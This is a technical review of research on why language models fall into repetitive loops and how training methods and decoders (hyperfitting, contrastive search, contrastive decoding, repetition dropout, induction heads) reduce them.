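One experiment examined how the unpruned model enters loops by replacing the first two tokens of each loop with an alternative from the model's two most likely candidates, then generating the rest again. The share of degenerate texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. The greedy result is more informative because greedy decoding would have produced the same loop again without the replacement. Under sampling, a second draw would have avoided many of the loops anyway.

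They propose a training method for each problem:

- FOCUS changes how the pruned model learns from the original one. Usual methods train the small model to match the large model's probabilities, but they put little direct pressure on tokens that the large model considers very unlikely. The small model can leave too much probability on those tokens, and sampling one may start a loop. FOCUS gives the large model's confident predictions more weight.
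- RePAIR collects loops from the pruned model and cuts each text just before the repetition begins. The original model then writes a better continuation. Training pushes the pruned model to give the good continuation a higher average log-probability than the loop, by a set margin.

On a pruned Llama-3.1-8B with nucleus sampling, the usual training left 7.3% of texts degenerate. Adding either unlikelihood training or DITTO lowered this to about 5.3%, while adding RePAIR lowered it to 2.2%. FOCUS alone lowered it to 1.7%. Combining FOCUS with RePAIR lowered it to 0.6% but raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.1. An AI judge preferred FOCUS and the usual training equally often, so less repetition again didn't guarantee better text.

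The two faults are also hard to repair separately. Lee and colleagues designed FOCUS mainly to keep a model from starting to repeat. But when they gave a model trained with it a sentence repeated ten times, the probability of continuing the repetition also rose more slowly than after the usual training.

Developers already use related methods in products. *DharmaOCR* describes training document-reading models with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The training data were pairs of transcriptions, with looping outputs as the rejected examples. This training cut degeneration by up to 87.6%, and the two finished models degenerated on 0.4% and 0.2% of the benchmark.

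### Overfitting that stops the loops

All of these methods give the model some signal about which text is bad. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, reduced repetition without such a signal. They fine-tuned pretrained models with the ordinary loss on 2,000 short passages of fiction, going through the set 20 times until the loss was close to zero. Developers normally avoid this, because a model that memorises its training examples usually gets worse at everything else.

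They then gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News and let them continue for 224 tokens with greedy decoding. Human judges compared each continuation with the original text. The table shows how often the judges rated the model's text at least as good as the original, and what share of its last 96 tokens was distinct. This share is low when text repeats.

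| Model | At least as good, before | After | Distinct tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 34.3% | 17.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 42.9% | 34.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 61.6% |

Human text scored 73.8% for distinct tokens. The hyperfitted Llama 8B, with no randomness, also beat the original model using nucleus sampling at temperature 0.7, which scored 38.5% with the judges and 57.0% for distinct tokens.

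The models do not appear to have been reciting memorised fiction. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages. When Carlsson and colleagues also forbade the model to continue any five-token run from those passages, the ratings hardly changed.

Meanwhile the models became much more certain and much worse at predicting human text. On the 300 originals, the average probability of Llama 8B's top token rose from 48% to 74% and its entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.46. Its perplexity rose from 13 to 103, because it now gave high probability to words that the human writers often hadn't chosen. In one example, a hyperfitted model gave "Manchester" almost no probability, but once "Manchester" had appeared it gave "United" 92.8%, even though neither word was in the training passages.

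### Why can a confident model avoid loops?

Inside a loop, the model is nearly certain of the next token, and lowering the temperature makes both certainty and looping more common. But certainty is not enough to cause loops, since a hyperfitted network can be very certain and still keep producing new words.

This is because entropy doesn't show which token is most likely. Greedy decoding loops when the most likely token is the one that repeats. Hyperfitting changes how the tokens are ranked, which lowering the temperature never does.

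*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared a hyperfitted TinyLlama with the original model, whose temperature was lowered to about 0.59 to match the hyperfitted model's average entropy. In the original's output, 60% of two-token sequences were repeats, compared with 14% for the hyperfitted model. The first figure was bound to stay high, since greedy output doesn't depend on temperature. Still, the comparison shows that one model can repeat far more than another even when their predictions are equally certain on average.

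Their entropy of 0.86 nats is about 1.2 bits. In the Mirostat experiments, GPT-2 began to repeat whole sentences when average surprisal fell below about 2.5 bits. This relationship between surprisal and repetition seems specific to the model tested, and training can change it.

The hyperfitted model's top choice differed from the original's at 43% of steps. To check whether hyperfitting had merely made certain words more likely regardless of context, Li and colleagues took the 500 tokens that had gained most and gave them a fixed boost in the original model. Even a tiny boost slightly increased repetition, and a large one made it much worse. The new ranking must therefore depend on the context.

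Nobody has fully explained why memorising a few passages produces this change. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training to near-zero loss teaches a model to rank an acceptable word first, which ordinary training doesn't strictly require. The choice of passages matters less than one might expect, since models trained on the same 2,000 passages in different orders still differed in about 30% of their top predictions. TinyLlama kept its more varied vocabulary when trained on as few as 16 passages.

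Hyperfitting doesn't always work. In Li and colleagues' tests, it barely reduced the share of repeated two-token sequences in Qwen2.5-1.5B's output, from 66% to 65%. Training small add-on weights in only the last five layers reduced it to 21%.

Carlsson and colleagues also tried image-GPT, the picture generator that Gwern had offered as a model that doesn't loop. With greedy decoding it produced repetitive patterns, and hyperfitting made its pictures look more like real objects. The researchers judged this by eye, but the result makes Gwern's example much less convincing and suggests that repetition doesn't depend on anything specific to human language.

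### What did the training remove?

Greedy decoding looped far less with one set of parameters than with another, and GPT-2 Large stopped looping when only the decoder changed, so the network and the decoder both contribute. A greedy loop needs a network that ranks the repeated token first and a decoder that always picks the top token, and changing either can break the loop.

Welleck and colleagues suggest that the usual objective taught the model to repeat, but their penalty doesn't show this, because it would make loops less likely whatever caused them. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* cites another possible cause, repetition in the training text, which correlates with repetition in models' output. Hyperfitting is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Welleck and colleagues' claim, since it reduces loops using the same objective they blame.

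In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that training can reduce a behaviour such as repetition by removing the mechanism behind it, building another that opposes it, or leaving it intact but making the model use it less. They identified small groups of internal units whose activity distinguishes repetitive text from ordinary text, then tracked them during further training. Training on example answers changed these patterns substantially, while training with rewards mostly preserved them and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. A model may therefore stop repeating itself but still have the mechanism that causes repetition.

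Wang and colleagues studied repetition alongside sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They assumed that sycophancy is a failure related to preferences and that repetition is a fault of generation, so their study can't settle whether preferences cause repetition.

The success of retraining can't rule out a preference for predictable text either, since unlikelihood training would push down the repeated tokens even in a network that had one. Hyperfitting shows this more clearly, because the loops disappear but the text remains highly predictable by the model's own probabilities. A preference for predictable text could therefore have remained intact. The same result weakens the case for suspecting such a preference, because a network can generate text that is highly predictable by its own probabilities without repeating anything.

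## What do contrastive search and contrastive decoding show?

Contrastive search and contrastive decoding are separate methods despite their similar names. Contrastive search uses one network and penalizes tokens that resemble the text so far. Contrastive decoding compares a large network with a small one and favors tokens to which the large one assigns a much higher probability than the small one does. Both methods date from 2022 and act during decoding, unlike the contrastive token objective, which is used in training.

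Contrastive search and contrastive decoding can avoid most loops with a decoder that searches for the highest score. They are evidence about the cause of loops because they normally need neither random choice, as sampling does, nor retraining, as hyperfitting does.

### Steering away from similar tokens

A network turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, which is its representation of that token in that context. Cosine similarity measures how alike two representations are by treating each list as an arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

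Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, introduced contrastive search. At each step, the decoder takes the k most likely tokens, with k usually between 3 and 10, and gives each one the score

(1 − α) × p − α × s

Here p is the token's probability and s is the greatest similarity between its representation and that of any earlier token. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and at α = 0 the method is greedy decoding. The decoder picks the token with the highest score. To find s, the network has to process the text with each candidate added, which makes the method slow.

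The table shows one choice with α = 0.6, using the earlier probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for". The similarities are invented, on the assumption that the text recently used "all" in a similar sentence.

| Next token | Probability | Greatest similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.90 | −0.364 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.60 | −0.228 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.270 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.70 | −0.388 |

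Greedy decoding would choose "all", but contrastive search chooses "the". Contrastive search can still repeat a word, such as a name, when the context makes it very likely. If "all" had a probability of 0.9, its score would be −0.18 and it would be chosen despite the similarity penalty.

### The narrow cone

In GPT-2 Small, Su and colleagues found that the representations of different tokens in a sentence had similarities above 0.95, meaning that the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. They argued that this property, called anisotropy, was an underlying cause of degeneration into repetitive text, because a model that barely distinguishes one token from another will naturally produce the same tokens at different steps.

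They therefore designed a training method, SimCTG, to spread the representations out. It adds a term to the usual loss for each pair of tokens in a training passage:

max(0, ρ − 1 + s)

Here s is the pair's similarity and ρ is a margin, which worked best at 0.5. With that margin, a pair with a similarity of 0.95 adds 0.45 to the loss before averaging, and a pair at 0.5 or below adds nothing.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, with and without this term, on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the share of four-token sequences that repeated within a 128-token continuation.

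| Decoder | Usual training | SimCTG |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.1% | 60.2% |
| Beam search | 66.6% | 64.6% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.43% | 0.37% |
| Contrastive search | 32.4% | 0.31% |

The rate for human writing was 0.28%. Contrastive search worked poorly on the ordinary network and very well on the SimCTG one. Human judges agreed, rating the fluency of its text 2.29 out of 5 with the ordinary network and 3.57 with SimCTG, compared with 3.71 for human writing. At first sight, these results support the theory.

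The greedy and beam search results are evidence against the idea that closely clustered representations cause repetition. SimCTG spread out the representations in the network's final layer, yet greedy decoding repeated almost as much as before. In one example, the SimCTG network's representations of a prompt about a video game were well spread, but beam search still produced a loop, repeating the complaint that the graphics were "too simplistic".

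### Most networks were never crowded

Later that year, Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, checked whether crowding was common. They measured 38 existing models, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters, across 16 languages. Their score was 1 minus the average similarity between tokens, so a crowded network scores close to 0.

Only the English GPT-2 Small (0.10) and GPT-2 Medium (0.25) were crowded. All the other models scored above 0.5. Su and Collier point out that earlier studies, which had treated crowding as a general property of such models, had examined only GPT-2 Small. Nobody yet knew why the two models were unusual.

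GPT-2 Large scored 0.70 for how well spread its representations are. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, most of the passages it generated with greedy decoding ended in loops, and Su and Collier also found that it repeated itself. They measured diversity by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that were distinct, so text without repetition scores 1. Greedy decoding scored 0.05 and beam search 0.04. A network with well-spread representations can therefore still loop most of the time.

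Yet contrastive search worked on GPT-2 Large without extra training, scoring 0.93 for diversity against 0.94 for nucleus sampling. Su and Collier also tested it on the unicorn prompt. This time the story described a team from the University of Bristol tracking the herd with GPS collars. It never got stuck repeating itself, though it was inconsistent about how many unicorns there were.

Five judges then compared continuations of 200 English prompts. They preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling in 64.2% of comparisons and nucleus sampling in 20.3%. In comparisons with human text, they preferred contrastive search 19.9% of the time, the human text 22.2% of the time, and neither the rest of the time.

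Judges preferred contrastive search to nucleus sampling in all 16 languages. In 12 of them, the difference between contrastive search and human text could have been due to chance. In the other four, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Russian, judges preferred the human text. Crowding doesn't explain these exceptions, because the models for those four languages scored between 0.62 and 0.77, while the model for Arabic, one of the 12, scored only 0.53. The continuations in this test were at most 64 tokens long, so loops had little time to form, and the English results on GPT-2 Large are better evidence about repetition.

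### Why the remedy outlived its theory

Crowding affects whether contrastive search works, even though it isn't the general cause of loops. If the four candidates in the worked example had similarities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.95, their penalties would be nearly equal, so "all" would score highest again and contrastive search would make the same choice as greedy decoding. Su and Collier found that the penalties for different candidates were nearly equal in GPT-2 Small and Medium and varied much more in the larger GPT-2 models.

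This explains the earlier results with SimCTG. The training had made the candidates different enough for the penalty to separate them, but it hadn't removed the cause of the loops, so greedy decoding kept producing them. When Su and Collier applied SimCTG to GPT-2 Large, where the penalty already worked, the training made no difference. Judges preferred the SimCTG version 26.9% of the time and the ordinary one 28.2%.

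A loop should also produce high similarity, whatever started it, because a network should represent a word in nearly the same way each time it returns in nearly the same context. Contrastive search uses that similarity to detect repetition, much as DRY uses matching runs of tokens.

The rule has another strength, which the theory of crowding doesn't cover. It compares probabilities, which can't exceed 1, while a presence penalty has to overcome log-odds, which can grow without limit as a loop continues. With α = 0.6, the decoder chooses a rival token over the loop token if the rival's similarity is lower by more than two thirds of the gap between their probabilities. For a loop token at 0.99 and a rival at 0.01, the similarity has to be 0.65 lower, and if the loop token's probability rises to 0.999999, the required difference rises only to 0.67. In a crowded network, where every similarity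 lies between 0.9 and 1, the decoder can choose a rival only if its probability is within 0.15 of the loop token's. Even in a well-spread network, the decoder can stay in a loop if none of the top k candidates has a low enough similarity.

Among these remedies, contrastive search is the clearest case of a method that kept working after the theory behind it failed. Other theories, such as Holtzman and colleagues' appeal to Grice's maxims, are still open to argument. The theory behind contrastive search made a claim that could be checked with a simple measurement, and Su, the lead author of both papers, reported that the claim was wrong for nearly every model. The method worked better on the models that lacked the supposed cause. Its early success was therefore not good evidence for the theory, because a remedy can work even when the supposed cause is absent.

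### Subtracting a weaker model

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, began from the observation that small models repeat themselves, drift off topic and contradict themselves more than large ones do. If a token is likely under both models, its probability may reflect a habit that they share. If it is much more likely under the large model, it may reflect something that only the large model has learned. They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur, and score each token by

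ln p_large − ln p_small

This score has two weaknesses. It can favour absurd tokens, because a tiny probability can still be far larger than an even tinier one. In one of the paper's examples, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 in a billion, but this was about 37,500 times what the small model gave it, so "NetMessage" had the highest score. The score can also be low for obvious tokens. After the fragment "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the token that completes "unicorn" scored close to zero.

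The plausibility cut-off deals with both problems. Before scoring, the decoder removes every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. This eliminates "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

The invented numbers below show the full rule at a point where the text has begun to repeat. The cut-off is 0.06, a tenth of 0.60.

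| Next token | Large model | Small model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last phrase | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Gives a new fact | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Changes the subject | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Makes no sense | 0.001 | 0.00001 | removed (would be 4.61) |

Greedy decoding on the large model would repeat the phrase, while contrastive decoding would state the new fact. In a similar example from Li and colleagues, the large model assigned higher probabilities to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text had already used, but contrastive decoding selected "1961", which had a probability of only 0.1.

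Their full method uses beam search to look for a continuation with a high total score. They tested it with 256-token continuations, pairing GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 Small, and Meta's OPT-13B with a version about a hundredth its size. The table shows the share of repeated four-token sequences in continuations of Wikipedia articles.

| Decoder | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
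| Greedy | 71.8% | 65.5% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 1.07% | 1.85% |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.41% | 0.47% |

Across three kinds of text and both pairs of models, human judges chose contrastive decoding as more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, and as more fluent 1.4 times as often. For stories generated by GPT-2 XL, however, they chose nucleus sampling as more fluent, by 49% to 40%.

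### Is maximising the fault?

Greedy decoding and beam search look for high-probability text and produce loops. Contrastive decoding uses the same large model and also looks for a maximum, but it mostly avoids loops. So loops depend on which quantity the decoder maximises, not just on the fact that it maximises.

Ordinary probability search is a special case of contrastive decoding, which makes the comparison unusually direct. If the small model gave every token the same probability, subtracting its scores would not change the ranking, and the decoder would again look for the most probable text. When Li and colleagues moved towards this case by raising the small model's temperature, which flattens its distribution, repetition increased. The text was also highly repetitive when they used the same network in both roles, which removed the difference in ability that the method relies on.

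Adding randomness to contrastive decoding usually increased repetition. When Li and colleagues turned the contrastive scores into probabilities and sampled tokens from them instead of searching, the text was more repetitive in eight of nine combinations of model and text type. This is probably because repeated tokens get low contrastive scores, so search avoids them but sampling still picks them sometimes. With ordinary probabilities, a repeated token often ranks first, and sampling reduces repetition by sometimes picking a different one.

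Li and colleagues scored three kinds of Wikipedia continuation under both objectives to see how changing the objective affects repetition. The table gives the average scores per token.

| Text | Log-probability, large model | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Sampled | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| Human | −3.20 | 0.62 |

Ranking by probability puts the repetitive text first and the human text last, and ranking by contrastive score reverses the order. A loop stays probable under ordinary search because each repeated token lowers the text's probability only slightly. Contrastive decoding gives the same loop a low score because even a small network can predict the next copy.

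These figures complicate Li and colleagues' explanation that the weaker model has the stronger tendency to repeat. The repetitive text has a positive contrastive score, so the large model must have given it more probability than the small one did, by a factor of about 1.23 per token. If the loops were the large model's own output, it would rate them highly. The method requires only that this ratio be lower on loops than on good text, which can happen even if the small model doesn't favour repetition more strongly than the large one.

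The subtraction also doesn't show what the two models have in common, because a habit from training, a correct prediction that another copy is coming, and a preference for predictable text would all tend to cancel out.

Li and colleagues draw on Grice to interpret the large model as a knowledgeable speaker and the small one as a less informed listener. On this view, good text is likely for the speaker but hard for the listener to predict. The results fit this interpretation, but the history of contrastive search is a reason not to count contrastive decoding's success as evidence for it.

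### When contrastive decoding still loops

The plausibility cut-off in contrastive decoding can trap the decoder in a loop, as Chen and Wang showed for min-p at 0.1, which is the same rule. If the repeated token's probability is above 10/11, or about 0.91, the cut-off always removes every other token, and the small model's scores no longer affect the choice. Beam search can still escape if it has kept a version of the text that branched off earlier.

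Li and colleagues expected the large model to be this confident only about easy and correct choices, such as finishing the word "unicorn". That may hold before a loop starts, but self-reinforcement can later make the model equally confident about the next copy of the repeated text.

Su and Xu (2022) give examples of repetitive output in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*. A continuation about a Korean War battle began with army units and then became a long string of the word "company". A story about a man lost on a mountain broke down into repetitions of "I". Su and Xu don't report the probabilities, so the cut-off is only a possible cause.

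The method also depends on choosing a suitable small model. Li and colleagues tried a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, but the text was poor because the trigram model's mistakes were too different from the large model's. In summarisation, subtracting a smaller summariser gave worse results than ordinary beam search. Both models' most probable summaries were already good, so the subtraction removed useful information. This is further evidence that searching for probable text is reasonable for some tasks.

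### Which method works better?

Su and Xu compared contrastive search with contrastive decoding on GPT-2 XL, using 150 prompts and four judges. The judges preferred contrastive search by 68.5% to 29.5% for news, 65% to 33% for Wikipedia and 67% to 32% for stories. Su helped invent contrastive search, so the comparison isn't neutral, though it used the contrastive decoding texts that Li and colleagues had released.

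MAUVE, the automatic measure of similarity to human text, gave the opposite ranking. It scored contrastive decoding between 0.91 and 0.93 and contrastive search between 0.78 and 0.85. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE doesn't reflect human preferences. However, they measured MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of texts that could run to 256, so their test may have missed loops that began later.

The MAUVE ranking reversed with a newer model, Meta's Llama-2-7B. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tuned each decoder separately for each kind of text and obtained these scores.

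| Decoder | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Contrastive search | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The gap between the two contrastive methods doesn't hold for every size of model. For news text from Llama-2-70B, both scored 0.95.

Contrastive decoding was more sensitive to its settings. Using one setting for every task instead of tuning it for each lowered its average performance on Llama-2-7B by 9.4%. Contrastive search was slower because it tests several candidates at every step. It took 1.5 times as long as greedy decoding for short texts and twice as long for texts of 1,024 tokens, while contrastive decoding took about 1.4 times as long as greedy decoding at any length.

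Shi and colleagues also found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, repeated itself much less under greedy decoding. Its MAUVE scores were 0.58, 0.78 and 0.81 on the same three kinds of text, so special decoders had less room to improve them. Its next-token predictions were also far more concentrated, with an average entropy of 0.52 on news compared with 2.37 for the original model. This agrees with the hyperfitting results, in which a network's predictions became more concentrated and its text less repetitive.

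### From repetition to reasoning

Contrastive decoding soon found a different use. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied a milder version to school mathematics problems. Apart from the cut-off, it multiplies each token's probability under the large model by

(p_large / p_small)^β

and rescales. At β = 0 this is the large model's own distribution, and as β grows the choice approaches Li and colleagues' original rule. With β = 0.25, the accuracy of LLaMA-65B on GSM8K rose from 51.0% to 57.7%.

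The improvement didn't come from preventing loops. In a hand check of 100 problems with β = 0.5, excessive repetition caused 4 errors under greedy decoding and 3 under contrastive decoding. With contrastive decoding, the model copied less from the question, skipped slightly fewer steps and misunderstood fewer problems. But it made more arithmetic mistakes, and its accuracy on a separate test of factual recall fell from 72.2% to 69.9%.

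The milder rule is a weaker remedy for repetition. In the table of invented numbers above, β = 0.5 gives the repeated phrase a weight of 0.50 and the new fact 0.40, so greedy selection would still repeat the phrase. It would choose the new fact only when β is above about 0.63.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists less repetition among the benefits of contrastive decoding. It states that the method doubles the computation, but the increase depends on the small model's size. O'Brien and Lewis estimated an increase of only 3.25% when they paired a 65-billion-parameter model with one of 1.5 billion.

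Recent work on contrastive decoding mostly addresses problems other than repetition. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) presents the method as a way to reduce false statements and reasoning errors, and proposes a way to make it faster. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses it to remove toxic language.

Other researchers have replaced the small model with a weakened version of the large one. One method in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also runs the model on the text prompt alone, without the recording, and subtracts the resulting predictions. *LoopCD* (2026) compares the final and earlier stages of a network that passes its calculations through the same layers several times. "Loop" refers to those passes, not to repeated text.

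Contrasting two models' predictions can also produce training material. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts a model's predictions before instruction training from its predictions afterward to generate examples for training other models. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses the difference between a strong and a weak model as a training signal, so the finished model can generate text without running both.

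Contrastive search has become a more specialised option. In *Generating Human-level Text with Contrastive Search in Transformers* (2022), Hugging Face introduced it to users of its software as the state of the art. By August 2025, Hugging Face was hosting the code as a community add-on.

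## Does repetition come from the training data or from the network?

The large and small models used in contrastive decoding both tend to repeat. This could be because they learned from similar text, or because networks of this kind readily copy recent text in their input. If the training text is responsible, a model trained on less repetitive text should repeat less. If the network is responsible, researchers should be able to find the parts that copy and stop loops by changing them.

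### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attributed repetition to language itself. Many English words tend to be followed by the same few words. For example, "involved", "interested" and "born" are all often followed by "in". A word's inflow is the sum of the probabilities with which other words lead to it. If those three words lead to "in" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, they add 2.1 to its inflow. Generated text keeps returning to high-inflow words, and each time it may continue with the same words as before.

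To make the argument exact, they used a simplified model in which the next word depends only on the current one. They measured its tendency to repeat by summing over all loop lengths k:

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ

B is the table of probabilities of moving from one word to another, and m is the average number of words that can follow a word. The trace, tr, adds up each word's probability of recurring after 2k steps, or two trips around a loop of k words. Dividing by mᵏ spreads this total over the paths the text could take. Under greedy decoding, only one word can follow each word, so m is 1 and a single loop makes the sum infinite.

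The analysis correctly predicts that truncation alone doesn't reduce repetition and can increase it at a fixed temperature. But the simplified model has no self-reinforcement. Its next word depends only on the current word, so the tenth copy of a phrase is no more likely than the second. Fu and colleagues extend their result to real networks by assuming that a network's probabilities differ from the table's by small random amounts, but inside a loop the differences are neither small nor random.

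Their remedy merges pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens before training, which reduces the inflow to "in". They tested it on Wikipedia text, adjusting the temperature so that each method's output was about as surprising as human writing. Merging gave 15.6% repeated sequences, compared with 19.5% for nucleus sampling and 73.3% for greedy decoding. Readers scored merging and nucleus sampling almost equally on repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38. In the paper's sample, text from the model trained with merged tokens states four times that a battalion took part in Operation Iraqi Freedom, changing little except the month.

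Inflow is also hard to separate from frequency, since common words follow many others. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* examined the token that each of 13 models most often ended up on when generating from very short contexts. In 12 of the models, that token was in the top tenth for inflow. But compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, it had unusually high inflow in only one model, so frequency is at least as good an explanation as inflow for why models end up on these tokens.

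### Sorting the training text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the influence of training data more directly in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, legal documents and research papers, and sorted the passages in each by how repetitive they were. They then split each sorted collection into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part.

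The main measure was the share of two-word sequences that had already occurred in the same text. Models trained on more repetitive parts of the data wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. Their output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

The sorting experiment leaves some doubt, because repetitive passages may also differ from others in subject or style. Li and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on the complete collections, using a method called repetition dropout. GPT-2 predicts each token using attention, which assigns weights to the earlier tokens and draws information from them accordingly. Repetition dropout randomly hides repeated sequences from attention during training, so the network often has to predict the next token without them.

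On Wikipedia, repetition dropout cut repeated two-word sequences from 47.1% to 9.8%, compared with 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of random tokens cut them only to 38.3%. With repetition dropout, repetition also fell from 51.7% to 10.2% on legal text and from 74.0% to 25.2% on web pages.

Li and colleagues present this as controlling how much repetition the model learns from. But the repeated words are still in the training text, and the model still has to predict them, though it can't rely on looking back at the earlier copies. The experiment therefore changes how the network learns to use attention, so it is also evidence for the network account.

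Repetition dropout raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 22.0 to 28.3, while random hiding raised it only to 23.5. To see how copying helps, Li and colleagues classified 300 cases of repetition in human text. About half served a grammatical purpose, a quarter were related to the topic, and a quarter arose because English has few ways to say something, as with "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrences from an ordinary GPT-2, only the topic words became noticeably harder to predict. A network that learns to copy can therefore predict ordinary articles better, since a name that has appeared once will often appear again.

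The pattern partly extends to larger models. In Meta's OPT family, repetition under greedy decoding fell steeply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still very repetitive.

Further training made Llama-2-7B repeat itself more or less, depending on the data. Before this training, 47.8% of the two-word sequences in its output were repeats. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a repetition rate of 5.5%, lowered the model's rate to 15.1%. Training on instruction data built from Wikipedia, with a repetition rate of 10.3%, raised the model's rate to 54.1%. The two datasets differ in more than repetition, but the result may help explain why chat models loop less than the models they were built from.

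### Do the older remedies share one explanation?

Li and colleagues argue that earlier remedies all work because they penalise repetition in the training data. They tested this on Fu and colleagues' merging and on ScaleGrad, which trains a network to favour unused words. They compared each full method with a version applied only to repeated words and a version applied only to an equally large random selection of words.

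| Training on Wikipedia | Share of words affected | Repeated two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 0% | 47.1% |
| Merging all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Merging only the repeated ones | 8.1% | 43.6% |
| Merging a random selection | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad on all earlier words | 100% | 12.5% |
| ScaleGrad on repeated words only | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| ScaleGrad on a random selection | 19.0% | 23.0% |

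The merging results support their claim. Merging repeated pairs gave about two thirds of the benefit, while merging random pairs made repetition worse. The ScaleGrad results are less clear, because penalising randomly selected words still achieved 70% of the full method's reduction, compared with 85% for repeated words. The random words had also appeared earlier in the text, so penalising them discourages reuse too.

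They didn't run this comparison on unlikelihood training. They extend the claim to it by analogy, because it also penalises words that have already appeared.

They also regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text. When they tested DITTO, which trains directly against self-reinforcement, it cut repeated four-word sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3%, whereas Xu and colleagues had halved them. Because results for the same method vary this much, small differences between remedies are weak evidence about causes.

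### Circuits that copy

The best-known copying mechanism inside a network is the induction head. An attention head is one of several units in each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their behavior. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again.

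Two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head marks each position with the token that came just before it. The later head attends to a position whose mark matches the current token, and makes the token at that position more likely to come next. In the unicorn story, a second "Universidad" would lead such a circuit to predict the "Nacional" that followed the first.

Induction heads rely on the current text rather than on which words usually go together in the training data, so they can copy sequences the network has never seen. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that even random strings of words became more probable when repeated. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that loops arise when induction heads dominate the output and suppress other heads' contributions.

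Individual neurons also contribute to repetition. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before and after repetition began. The neurons whose activity rose most were concentrated in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons produce it.

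Switching these neurons off reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem, and they leave the other 70% unexplained. The split is uncertain because other parts of a network may compensate when neurons are switched off. In two of the three English models, the neurons didn't correspond closely to induction heads.

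Hiraoka and Inui raised the neurons' activity while Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sink drains. The model finished its sentence, then began copying sentences it had written before the change. Raising the activity of random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer, so disturbing a network at random can cause repetition too.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They amplified one feature at a time and called those that made the text repetitive "repetition features".

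In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying all of these features raised a repetition score from 0.28 to 0.62 on questions that asked for lists, while amplifying the same number of other features raised it only to 0.29. Part of this difference is expected, because Yao and colleagues had selected the features with the same kind of test. Switching the features off provides better evidence. It lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.19 on the list questions, but only from 0.19 to 0.17 on simple factual ones. The features found on several sets of questions concerned names, times and mathematics, and some of them may cause repetition merely by keeping the model on one subject.

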